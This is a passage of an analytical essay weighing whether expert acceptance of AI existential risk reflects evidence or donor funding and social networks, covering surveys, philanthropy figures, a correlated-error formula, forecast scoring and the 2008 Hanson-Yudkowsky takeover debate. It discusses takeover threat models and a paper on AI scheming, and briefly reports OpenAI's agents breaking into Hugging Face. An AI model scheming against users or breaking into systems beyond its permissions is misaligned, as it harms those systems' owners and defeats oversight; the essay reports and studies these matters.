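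McLean (2024), in *Big Picture AI Safety*, found much such disagreement among the 17 AI safety experts he interviewed between March 2023 and February 2024. Seven accepted, to some degree, the standard story in which a misaligned system takes over, and two explicitly rejected it. Others worried more about extreme inequality or a slow loss of human influence. Four thought progress would probably become extremely fast once AI could do AI research, and one thought this unlikely. Several complained that their own field was too insular or relied too much on theory. McLean did not ask everyone every question, so the eight who said nothing about takeover may have held either view. He also chose people partly for their diverse opinions and could not get an interview with anyone at MIRI, so the sample probably understates how many safety researchers hold views like Yudkowsky's.

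AI systems are themselves the newest candidates for expert status. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The best models now forecast about as well as superforecasters, so their estimates deserve some attention. But the models learned from overlapping collections of human writing, much of it by the people in the table above, so by Goldman's reasoning their answers are worth far fewer than 241 independent opinions.

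### Signatures and survey answers

Warners often cite signed statements as evidence of consensus, above all the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk* of 2023. The organisers of a statement count only the people who signed, so a thousand signatures might represent nearly everyone they asked or a small minority. A survey also records how many people were asked. AI Impacts, for example, knows that 85% of the researchers it contacted did not reply, and those who did could answer "zero".

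In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan. They said there was "a real risk" that AI development would accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control it. They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the automation of AI research. They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and an employee who put the chance of disaster at 2% could readily sign.

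The statement is still informative, because these people work closest to the most capable systems and many of them would lose money in a slowdown. It shows that concern about control is common enough inside the laboratories for senior staff to express it publicly, though not what the typical employee believes.

Individual estimates are even harder to combine. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) lists several from current and former staff of AI laboratories. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10%. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, said about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Each was answering a different question, and people with alarming views are more likely to make the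 news.

### Where there is a consensus

No consensus covers AI risk as a whole, but opinion on several of the seven claims is clear enough to say who dissents.

| Claim | State of expert opinion | Who dissents |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Human-level AI is feasible and momentous | Broad agreement | Skeptics who think it will never arrive |
| 2. It could come within decades | Most think it possible; split over when | People who rule it out, or who are sure it is a few years away |
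| 3. Progress will be sudden and confined to one project | Little evidence either way | Unknown |
| 4. Capable systems would tend to seek power | Split about evenly | Neither side |
| 5. Intended goals are hard to instil | Modest majority agree | Skeptics who think alignment is easy |
| 6. Catastrophe is the likely default | Large majority appear to disagree | Warners who expect doom |
| 7. The proposed remedies would help | Majority for more safety research, and lately for slowing down | Opponents of any extra effort; supporters of a permanent ban |

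Claim 6 is about what happens without unusual effort or luck, whereas most surveys ask for the overall chance of catastrophe, so they don't test the claim directly. An expert could answer 5% because they trust people to make that effort. The closest question in the AI Impacts survey asked respondents to assume that machines outperform people at every task, and 38% of them gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome such as extinction. The other 62% gave less than 10%, so they did not consider such an outcome "likely".

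On claim 7, more experts support delaying AGI than abandoning it. In Field's survey, 42% wanted people to build AGI "eventually, but not soon", and 7% thought people should never build it.

A danger skeptic who says that catastrophe is improbable agrees with most AI researchers. A skeptic who says that the risk is zero, or that nobody should be working on it, is a dissenter, because about three quarters of Field's respondents thought technical researchers should be concerned. LeCun is a dissenter in this sense, since by Field's account he considers the probability effectively zero.

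Yudkowsky is a dissenter too. The concern he helped start is now respectable, but his near-certainty of doom is far from the median estimate of every group in the table, including people who work on existential risk professionally.

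## Testing whether money and social networks explain the acceptance

Many of the experts who take AI risk seriously share donors, employers and friends. Critics can therefore argue that the concern spread because a few rich people paid for it and a close-knit community passed it on, so agreement would have grown even if the claims were false. The more of the acceptance these donors and their friends produced, the less expert agreement supports the claims. If they produced all of it, the agreement would be no evidence for the claims, but it wouldn't be evidence against them either.

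### The explanation at full strength

The biggest donor to AI safety is Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that Coefficient Giving gave the field $400 million in 2025, out of roughly $550 million from all the funders listed. Many of the digest's figures are guesses, and it counts some money twice because funders give to one another. Even so, the couple seems to provide well over half of the field's philanthropic funding.

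| Year | Open Philanthropy's giving on AI safety | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | $1.2 million | Technical safety |
| 2017 | $43.2 million | Technical safety, including $30 million for OpenAI |
| 2021 | $81.7 million | Technical safety |
| 2023 | About $46 million | AI safety |
| 2024 | $168 million | Technical safety, security and building up the field |
| 2025 | $351 million | The same |
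| 2026 | Over $1 billion expected | The same |

The figures up to 2023 come from a 2026 dataset of 323 events in the field's history, and the later ones from Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). The two sources use different categories, which accounts for part of the jump between 2023 and 2024. In 2023 the technology writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt estimated that effective altruists had put about half a billion dollars into organisations concerned with existential risk from AI. At its 2026 pace, Coefficient Giving alone would commit that much in about six months.

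The money paid for more than research. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, and Karnofsky, by then Open Philanthropy's executive director, joined OpenAI's board. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) says that close involvement with such a laboratory could help by "raising the general profile and legitimacy" of work on AI risk. It also discloses that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, two OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy, lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Hoffman (2017) argued in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* that the two organisations were really exchanging validation. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

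In 2019 the donor gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University that advises the American government. Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* lists Luke Muehlhauser as the grant's investigator. He had answered Karnofsky's critique in 2012 as head of the Singularity Institute, and by then he worked for Karnofsky's organisation. CSET later put its total funding for 2019 to 2025 at more than $100 million, most of it from the same donor.

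Politico reported in October 2023 that Open Philanthropy was paying, through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Donors with ties to effective altruism also pay for much of the training of new safety researchers, according to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, an article in Transformer, which covers AI policy. Transformer discloses there that its own main funder is Coefficient Giving. Coefficient Giving has also given grants to the Forecasting Research Institute and AI Impacts, two groups that measure expert opinion.

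A student could therefore come across the idea on a forum, train on a donor's stipend and take a job at a donor's institute. The same donor might then pay her to advise a senator, and a journalist funded by that donor might quote her as an expert. Her career would never have depended on convincing anyone who doubted the idea.

Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott argue in *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (2025) that effective altruists aim to reshape whole fields of expertise as well as fund work within them. They draw on interviews with effective altruists and people around them. If donors help decide who becomes an expert, the number of experts who hold a view partly reflects the donors' choices.

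Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, accepts much of this. In *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, Smith (2026) asked him whether organisations such as Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems, would exist without philanthropy. He said they clearly would not.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Money alone doesn't explain how a belief survives once people hold it. Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues studied this in 2024. They describe the people who work on AI safety as an epistemic community, meaning a group with shared values and shared ways of producing knowledge. Princeton CITP, the university's Center for Information Technology Policy, gives an outline of the work, which identifies four mechanisms. Each could spread a false belief as well as a true one:

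- **Online community-building.** Forums introduce newcomers to people who already share the concern, and careers advisers direct them to jobs where it is taken for granted.
- **Forecasting.** Members turn their beliefs about AI into probabilities and dates, which outsiders may then quote as if they were measurements.
- **Safety research.** Members often publish first on the community's own forums, where the readers who check a paper mostly share its assumptions.
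- **Prize competitions.** Cash awards draw in outsiders, but the sponsors choose the questions and usually the judges.

Open Philanthropy ran an essay contest in 2023 to test its own views about AI. A reader complained that the judges shared Open Philanthropy's outlook. One of the organisers replied that most entrants would probably share it too.

Ahmed and her colleagues show how the community works, but without a comparison group they can't say how much each mechanism changed anyone's mind. Cancer research also has careers advice, conferences and prizes, so their presence doesn't show that a field is studying an imaginary problem. A better sign of trouble would be a habit that protects weak claims from criticism. Ahmed and her colleagues did note a heavy reliance on trust and reputation, according to *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026), which recommends that researchers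 publish enough for outsiders to check their claims.

Transformer quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher, who said that hiring someone he already knew was much easier than vetting "a random person from the internet". It also quotes a paper on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly works against its users. The paper raises the concern that a small, overlapping group of researchers writes most of the alarming papers on scheming, and that people who already fear rogue AI may read too much into what a model does. It compares this with mistakes in research on ape language about fifty years ago, though it takes the risk itself seriously. The warning applies directly to claim 4 (that capable systems would tend to seek power), because experiments are supposed to provide evidence that doesn't depend on what researchers already believe.

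Dissent can also harm the people who voice it. Two researchers who criticised the methods of existential-risk studies in 2021 said they had lost friends, collaborators and mentors as a result. Colleagues disagreed about whether funders would stop funding the pair and their institutions. If even a few critics stay quiet for such reasons, there is less agreement in private than there appears to be in public.

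AI ethics is also a closed circle. Its members concentrate on present harms such as discrimination and often regard talk of extinction as a distraction. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, mapped co-authorship in AI safety and AI ethics using 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They report that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field or the other. The share was 73.5% for safety researchers and 68.2% for ethics researchers, so the two communities are about equally closed.

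The headline figure probably overstates that split. Just over half of the authors with at least two papers had written work that matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where safety researchers publish a lot, which could have made the safety community look more open than it is. Someone who discounts the warners because they mostly talk to each other should discount their academic critics by nearly as much. *Whose Safety?* (2026) criticizes the safety community's insularity and overlapping funders but doesn't apply that test to the critics it cites.

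### Who believed before the money came

If money produced the belief, the money should have come first. For the largest donor, it came after the belief. Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* is Karnofsky's full account of how he changed his mind, and Karnofsky (2016) summarizes it in *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*.

He had first heard the argument in 2007, and he gave most weight to the fact that hardly anyone with relevant expertise endorsed it. He guessed that the experts had a strong objection they weren't bothering to state, and that it was probably his own distinction between tools and agents. If he was right, AI researchers would demolish the argument once somebody put it to them in a respectable form.

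Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and got to know more people who worked on machine learning. Most of their colleagues had no interest in AI risk but didn't seem to have concrete reasons for rejecting it, and some avoided the subject for fear of looking unserious. Karnofsky skimmed Bostrom's *Superintelligence* before it was published in 2014 and thought it made much the same case as the institute he had criticised, only more carefully. He would have strongly predicted that AI researchers would ignore or pan it.

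Stuart Russell agreed with part of the case for AI risk, Karnofsky found the published criticisms of it weak, and he saw no AI researcher use the tool argument. Reports from the Puerto Rico conference in January 2015 persuaded him that researchers did not have hidden objections. He had also learned more about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and reward, and thought it might make agents easier to build than tools. By early 2015 he considered misalignment a real risk. Open Philanthropy helped fund a round of research grants later that year, and in 2016 Karnofsky announced in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that the subject would be a major priority.

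Nobody paid Karnofsky to believe this, and he had argued publicly against the cause. His reasoning was also sound up to a point, because he had made a guess that could be proved wrong and dropped it when it was. But he had learned only that the experts had no good reply, which does not show that the warners were right. He concluded that no academic field contained the relevant expertise, so the lack of a reply could not count as an expert judgment on the warnings.

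Karnofsky's account is much weaker evidence against the influence of social networks. He writes that his growing respect for the effective altruism community made him more willing to believe its arguments about AI, and that those arguments increased his respect for the community. He then resolved to give more weight to whatever it took seriously. This may have been reasonable, but it made the field's main donor less independent of the people he was paying. He later married Daniela Amodei and went to work at Anthropic, which she had co-founded.

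Several of the best-known experts also spoke publicly about AI risk before they received funding. Russell discussed the danger in 2013 and 2014, and Open Philanthropy gave $5.6 million for his new centre at Berkeley in 2016. Bengio changed his mind in 2023, two years before donors backed his non-profit, LawZero. In these cases the money went to people who already agreed. It still helped them reach more people and take on students, which matters to anyone who judges the concern by how many people voice it.

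Hinton, who was 75 and already famous when he left Google, is the hardest case for the explanation. He could still have absorbed the worry from colleagues, but grants do little to explain his views. But LeCun didn't depend on these donors either, and he was not persuaded. The individual cases show that someone could believe in the risk without being paid, but they can't show how common this was, because there are so few of them and reporters are far more interested in converts than in professors who haven't changed their minds.

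### Grants, models and the timing of opinion

If money explained the acceptance, opinion should also have risen and fallen with the grants. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had been a major donor to effective altruist causes, and his Future Fund had given AI safety an estimated $32 million in about half a year. That money stopped at once, and some recipients had to give it back. Open Philanthropy's giving in 2023 was also well below its 2021 level. Yet in 2023 Hinton and Bengio changed their minds, and the heads of the laboratories signed the statement on extinction. OpenAI had released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, so the timing fits progress in the models much better than it fits changes in funding.

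Grants can take years to have an effect, however. Open Philanthropy funded the Center for AI Safety, which organised the statement on extinction. Another fund, financed by the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, gave a record $42.3 million in 2023 and filled part of the gap left by FTX. When journalists and ministers suddenly wanted to discuss dangerous AI, donors had already funded people who could talk to them. Donors therefore helped to determine whom the public heard from, although the models probably determined when it started listening.

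Opinion among AI researchers as a whole hardly followed the grants. AI Impacts asked them in 2016, 2022 and 2023 how likely human-level AI was to have an extremely bad long-run result, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% each time. The three surveys reached somewhat different groups, so small changes could have gone unnoticed. But in 2016 Open Philanthropy had barely begun to spend money on the subject, and most of the researchers surveyed had no connection with the organization. Its money therefore can't have produced the 2016 estimate, and it doesn't seem to have raised the estimate over the next seven years.

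The typical researcher's estimate of the chance of an extremely bad outcome did not grow, but more people began to say in public what a minority had believed for years. This also counts against the account some warners sometimes give, in which AI risk became more accepted because the field gradually recognised the truth.

Money and concern have risen together since 2023, which better fits the idea that money explains the acceptance. According to EA Global's *How sure are we about this AI stuff?* (2018), only about 5% of Open Philanthropy's grants at that time were aimed at risks from AI. In 2026 the organization, now called Coefficient Giving, expects to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, out of roughly $2 billion for all causes. But it attributes its faster spending largely to rapid progress in AI and to experts who now expect powerful systems sooner. If new models caused both the spending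 and the concern, the two would rise together even if neither affected the other.

Philanthropy probably still provided more money than governments, so the 2026 dataset of 323 events seems to be only a weak additional argument against the explanation. Its compiler concludes that government money overtook philanthropy around 2023, when Britain and then other countries began to pay for safety institutes, but the comparison depends on which of the dataset's figures one uses. The dataset puts Open Philanthropy's giving at about $177 million counting only itemised grants, or about $305 million using the donor's annual totals. It records about $339 million of government money, part of which is multi-year budgets announced in advance. Coefficient Giving's own figures for 2024 and 2025 alone add up to $519 million.

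Government money is not wholly independent of the donors. Christiano, who once shared a house with Karnofsky, became head of safety at the American government's AI institute, and Transformer reports that he is married to a senior AI adviser at Coefficient Giving. In *lukeprog's quick takes*, Muehlhauser credits dozens of people working "mostly behind-the-scenes for years" with most of the concrete progress, including the network of government institutes and the controls on chip exports. He helped fund such work, so he has reason to think well of it, but he was also well placed to see it.

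Nobody can observe what would have happened without the donors. A commenter on the forum post *The AI people have been right a lot* suspects that the pope and the United Nations might have made the same statements anyway, because *2001: A Space Odyssey* and *The Terminator* had already made the idea familiar. Films alone can't explain the acceptance, since AI researchers had seen them too and were mostly unconcerned. Films and machines that hold a conversation might together have caused general unease, but they would have been less likely to produce detailed proposals for testing models before release, which required people who had spent years on the subject.

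### What the larger purse predicts

Experts have not become calmer about AI risk since 2016, which counts against the crude theory that the side with more money wins the argument. The companies that build AI have always had far more money than the donors. Microsoft alone put about $13 billion into OpenAI, more than 400 times Open Philanthropy's grant. In August 2025 the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and others launched Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. It started with more than $100 million, about as much as CSET had received in six years.

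The comparison weakens the money explanation less than it appears to. Microsoft was paying for computers and products and had no particular interest in what professors thought about extinction, while Open Philanthropy was spending on almost exactly that. A few million dollars can also change an empty field more than a few billion can change a crowded industry. The political money on the other side arrived late and is aimed at legislators.

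Commercial money seems to shape what people say. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched researchers' papers for anything unflattering, and that this affected which projects people were willing to start. A former OpenAI researcher said it was much easier to get approval for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its drawbacks. In *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, Hendrix (2024) relays a broader argument from the researchers Jenna Burrell and Jacob Metcalf that the wealth and ideology of a few industrialists limit what mainstream computer science can publish.

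This explanation traces calm about AI risk to causes other than the evidence. If it is right, reassuring papers from the industry deserve less trust, and an employee who warns about the employer's product deserves more attention than usual. But Transformer points out that companies can also benefit from warnings, by using them to present themselves as the responsible people to build a dangerous technology.

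The two sources of money are also beginning to merge. Smith cites an estimate by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe that the planned share sales of Anthropic and OpenAI would create about $370 billion of new philanthropic assets. He describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives. According to the funder bulletin, the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, is expected to provide another $250 million for AI safety in 2026. Much of the money for studying the dangers of AI may soon come from people who got rich by building it. These donors might prefer research that makes AI look manageable or research that makes it look momentous, so an onlooker will find it harder to tell which bias to correct for.

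### Paying for attention and paying for belief

A grant that pays people to examine or publicise a claim buys attention for it, but buys belief only if the money depends on what they conclude. The difference matters because attention can reveal that a claim is false, and many of the AI researchers in Field's survey had barely heard of the argument about power-seeking.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 researchers are worried about AI and 10 of them say so in public. A donor then pays for conferences, press officers and sabbaticals, and 80 of the 100 speak up. Someone who follows the news sees eight times as many worried experts, although nobody has changed their mind. A survey of all 1,000 would still find 10% worried. This is roughly the pattern of 2016 to 2023, when statements and headlines multiplied and the median estimate stayed at 5%.

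Some of Open Philanthropy's decisions look like payments for attention. When it founded CSET, it said it was worried that heavy regulation of AI might be premature and that the new centre could do harm by attracting regulators too early. Several of the centre's first staff came from intelligence and defence posts and had careers that didn't depend on one donor, which would have made CSET an odd choice for a funder that only wanted to buy agreement.

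But people can easily cross the line without intending to. According to the funder bulletin, Coefficient Giving usually finds its grantees through its own research and not through open applications, so it chooses among people its staff know or can find. A grant-maker who believes in the danger will tend to think that people who share that belief have better judgement. If worried applicants get a second grant while unworried ones leave for other careers, the field can look unanimous after ten years even though no one has lied or been bribed.

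Grants are most useful when their results can surprise the donor and convince a stranger. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI brought in Redwood Research to help analyse the attack. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November. An outsider may reasonably wonder whether such a group would play down an alarming incident or exaggerate it. But the break-in happened regardless of who paid the analysts, and outsiders can dispute the analysis if they can see the logs. Money can much more easily influence someone's estimate of the chance of extinction, because no one can check that estimate against anything.

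### How many independent opinions a hundred experts provide

Shared donors and friends don't make experts' agreement worthless, but they reduce the number of opinions it contains. Statisticians have a simple way to calculate by how much. Suppose that n experts each estimate the same quantity, that they are equally accurate, and that the errors of any two of them have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one expert's mistake tells you nothing about another's. If r is 1, they all make the same mistake. Writing σ² for the variance of one expert's error, the variance of the error in their average is:

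σ² × (1 + (n − 1)r) / n

With m fully independent experts the variance would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent experts:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For 100 experts whose errors correlate at 0.3, this is 100 divided by 30.7, or about 3.3.

| Correlation of errors | 10 experts count as | 100 experts count as | 1,000 experts count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 100 | 1,000 |
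| 0.05 | 6.9 | 16.8 | 19.6 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.3 | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

The effective number never exceeds 1/r, however large the group. Ten experts with nearly independent errors therefore provide more evidence than a thousand whose errors correlate at 0.3. At that correlation, adding 900 members to a community of 100 barely raises the effective number, while adding one equally good expert whose errors are independent of theirs raises it from 3.3 to 4.3, provided that the onlooker gives that person's view enough weight. This is a reason to give more weight to one convert from outside, such as Hinton, than to the next hundred graduates of a training programme.

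The effect on a probability can be enormous. Suppose that each independent endorsement of a warning has a likelihood ratio of 1.5, and that an onlooker starts with odds of 1 to 99. A hundred independent endorsements would multiply the odds by 1.5 to the power of 100, a number with 18 digits, and make the warning practically certain. With 3.3 endorsements the odds rise by a factor of about 3.8, and the probability goes from 1% to somewhat under 4%. (This is only a rough guide, because the formula applies to averages of numerical estimates and not strictly to yes-or-no endorsements.)

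No one has measured r for opinions about AI risk, and the 0.3 is only an illustration. Agreement alone doesn't show how high r is, because r describes shared errors, and people can also agree because they have seen the same good evidence. Two geologists who both say that the Earth is billions of years old are an example. A high r requires something that would mislead many people in the same direction, such as a donor's preferences, a persuasive book or a career that depends on giving one answer.

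Skeptics' errors are correlated too. They often trained in the same departments, work for the same few companies and grew up hearing the same jokes about killer robots. When experts and superforecasters predicted AI's progress in mathematics, both gave figures that were much too low, which made them too calm. This shared mistake suggests that their errors about the speed of AI were far from independent.

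### How much of the acceptance the explanation can bear

Money and social networks best explain the institutions. Most of the independent research groups, training programmes and policy fellowships would not exist, or would be far smaller, without a handful of donors, as Berger himself says. Money and networks probably also explain much of how governments took up the subject, including which experts they consulted and which measures they had ready. Someone who sees a long list of AI safety researchers agreeing should count it as a few independent opinions, perhaps fewer than ten.

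Donors' money explains much less about people whose views and incomes do not depend on it. The median estimate of 5% among AI researchers came before nearly all of the money, and Hinton's change of mind had no obvious connection to it. The laboratories' founders are in between. Several of them learned the arguments from the early network, and Musk and others financed OpenAI before Open Philanthropy did, so personal ties may explain beliefs of theirs that grants can't.

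The explanation also affects some of the seven claims more than others. It casts little doubt on claim 1, that human-level AI is feasible and would be momentous, because companies that don't need philanthropy have bet their own money on it. It casts the most doubt on the agreement about claim 6, that catastrophe is the likely default, because the people who hold that view are concentrated in the small community that donors built. It doesn't undermine the early warners' own reasons, which they had before there was significant funding.

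Better data could settle much of this. The MATS programme, which trains safety researchers, now admits applicants at a rate nearly as low as Harvard's, so it must reject many people who were almost good enough. Someone could ask those who narrowly got in and those who narrowly missed to estimate the risk when they apply and again five years later. If the two groups end up equally worried, training and salaries don't create the belief. If the successful applicants become much more worried, they may have learned something or picked up their colleagues' opinions. Their record on checkable predictions would help to show which.

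Donors could supply the most revealing figures. Coefficient Giving knows which of its grantees published results that made AI look less dangerous, and whose grants it renewed. If it renews grants about as often after reassuring findings as after alarming ones, the suspicion that it pays people to believe AI is dangerous becomes much weaker.

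## Deciding what counts as vindication and scoring the predictions

Observers can now compare many of the early warners' predictions with events, however much money and friendship helped spread the warnings. The predicted catastrophe has not happened, so nobody can yet score the warning as a whole. The individual claims within it are easier to score if people agree beforehand what would count for or against each one.

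### What would count

Official acceptance of the warnings would not count as vindication. Most of the officials behind the Bletchley Declaration and the White House accord were not equipped to find a mistake in the warners' reasoning, so their signatures are little evidence that it is sound. To count, evidence has to bear on one of the seven claims.

The lack of a catastrophe so far is also weak evidence against the warners. Suppose a warner puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% this century but only 1% by the end of 2026, because they expect the dangerous systems to come later. The warner then gives a 99% chance that 2026 ends without a catastrophe, and a firm skeptic gives 100%. The likelihood ratio is 0.99, so that outcome would barely favor the skeptic. Warners who named early dates lose much more credibility when those dates pass, as Yudkowsky did with 2010.

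A warner can be right about how important AI is, what makes it dangerous, or how things turn out, and can easily be right about one of these but not the others. Alfred Wegener was right that the continents had moved, but he suggested that tides and the Earth's rotation had pushed them, and those forces are far too weak. His critics correctly rejected that explanation, but they were wrong to reject the movement itself.

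People can also be right by luck. Someone who predicted in 2005 that AI would be very powerful by 2026, because a tiny team would soon discover the secret of intelligence, would have got the date roughly right for a bad reason. The reason matters to anyone deciding whether to believe that person's next prediction, which will probably come from the same reasoning.

A correct prediction that AI would become important should raise the estimated chance of catastrophe, but only by a limited amount. Suppose an onlooker in 2010 gave a 30% chance that very capable AI would arrive this century, and a 10% chance of catastrophe if it did. The overall chance of catastrophe was then 3%. If the same person now puts the chance of arrival at 95% and keeps the 10% unchanged, the overall chance more than triples to 9.5%, even though the onlooker has learned nothing about whether capable AI is dangerous.

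### Forecasts need numbers and a rival

In December 2008 Yudkowsky posted a list of the inventor Ray Kurzweil's old forecasts for 2009, many of which were failing. Kurzweil had expected people to dictate most text and intelligent roads to guide their cars. Hanson commented that a fair score requires a probability for each item and someone else's forecast of the same items to compare against. The exchange appears in Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*.

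A reader can compare two forecasters by dividing the probability the first gave to what actually happened by the probability the second gave to it. The result, called a likelihood ratio, shows how far to shift trust from one forecaster to the other.

Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, who both take AI risk seriously but disagree about how suddenly AI will advance, produced one such pair. In 2021 and 2022 they estimated the chance that AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025. Yudkowsky said at least 16%, and Christiano said 8%. AI reached that standard in July 2025, so the ratio of their estimates is at least 2 in Yudkowsky's favour. The ratio of Yudkowsky's estimate to the superforecasters' 2.3% on a similar question is about 7.

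This is a small but real success for Yudkowsky. The same rule heavily penalizes confident mistakes. A forecaster who gives 99% to something that doesn't happen has given only 1% to what did happen, and loses by 50 to 1 to someone who said 50%.

Most early warnings did not include probabilities, and rival theories often agree about the near future. Yudkowsky told Christiano that they would both extrapolate existing trends until shortly before the end. Christiano answered that Yudkowsky then could not come back in five years and say that the world looked as he had predicted. That seems right, because when rivals make the same prediction, its success doesn't favor either of them.

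### Capability and dates

Researchers at METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, have produced the most useful measure for claim 1, that human-level AI is feasible and momentous, and claim 2, that it could come within decades. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on a set of tasks and ran AI models on the same tasks. A model's time horizon is how long people take to do the tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate.

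The best public models had a time horizon of about an hour in March 2025. By November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put it at up to 27 hours on a newer, harder set of tasks.

METR originally estimated that time horizons doubled every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, put the newer rate at about tenfold a year and predicted it would slow in 2026 or 2027. The November estimate was a doubling every 3.6 months, still about tenfold a year, so the predicted slowdown had not begun.

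The tasks mostly involve software, and a computer can check many of the answers. An AI with a 27-hour horizon also fails half of the tasks of that length, a failure rate few employers would accept from a person. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, adds that nobody has a true scale for AI ability. One degree Celsius is the same amount of heating anywhere on the thermometer, but going from one hour to two may not be the same improvement as going from 13 to 26. The horizons show that AI has advanced a long way, but whether it advanced "exponentially" or in leaps depends partly on the choice of measure.

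Open problems in mathematics provide a test that AI companies did not design, because mathematicians posed them long ago. In November 2026 a proof produced with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, open since 1859. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Scott Aaronson (November 2026) described how Anthropic and then OpenAI released proofs of VP ≠ VNP on 23 November. This algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem had been open since the late 1970s.

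In 2011, Salamon and Muehlhauser defined human-level AI as matching people in virtually every area of interest, and by that strict definition it has not arrived. But people who called the subject fantasy or put human-level AI centuries away were wrong. The early warners deserve credit for predicting that AI would be important, and less for their dates. Yudkowsky's dates were too early. Chalmers said in 2010 that he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, which now looks too cautious.

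### The debate of 2008

The fullest debate over Claim 3, that progress would be sudden and confined to one project, took place between Hanson and Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias* in November and December 2008. They debated it again in June 2011 in front of the staff of Jane Street, a trading firm. Both expected machines to eventually do most of the world's thinking, but they disagreed about whether one small project could get far ahead of everyone else.

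Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" for what he expected. A small team has some new insights, combines them with published ones, and writes a program clever enough to improve its own code. Each improvement makes the program better at finding the next, until it far surpasses its makers. He gave several reasons to think that a few insights could be enough:

- Chimpanzees' brains resemble ours in most respects, but chimpanzees have no science at all, so a small change in design can make an enormous difference.
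- The human genome holds about 750 megabytes, most of it apparently junk, so the design of the brain can't contain a huge number of separate ideas.
- Evolution, a slow and simple process, produced the brain by accident, and people who understood intelligence should do better.
- Neurons are about a million times slower than transistors, and human thinking has many known flaws that a designer could correct.

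He also thought that a well-designed mind would need little data and few computing operations, and wrote that people who put their faith in computing power were imagining themselves hitting the problem "with a really big rock". He mocked a plan to buy a supercomputer that matched the brain's operations per second and run the best available neural networks on it, which is fairly close to what the leading laboratories later did.

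Hanson asked readers to imagine UberTool, a company that secretly uses its tools to improve its tools until it can take over the world. He thought the nearest real case was Douglas Engelbart, who saw in 1962 that computers could help people build better computer tools. Engelbart's team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, but within a few years he had lost most of his funding. Hanson concluded that good tools need thousands of small insights from a large community of makers and users, as well as a few big ones.

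Hanson made the same point about minds by separating architecture, the basic design of a system, from content, the many small pieces of knowledge in it. If content matters most, developers will copy and trade it, and the whole industry will grow together. Even twenty deep insights, each making a system twice as effective, would multiply its power by only about a million (2^20). Hanson thought this was far too little to overpower the world, which he guessed would take a gain of more than twenty orders of magnitude. To grow by twenty orders of magnitude in a week, a system would have to double its power roughly every two and a half hours.

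Yudkowsky answered that he had not meant a gain of twenty orders of magnitude in a week. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of a hundredfold to a millionfold before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and further gains after that. He added that a rise lasting two years would still support his argument. Hanson replied that if people noticed such an AI after one year, they would have another year to destroy it, but Yudkowsky thought a team could keep it secret.

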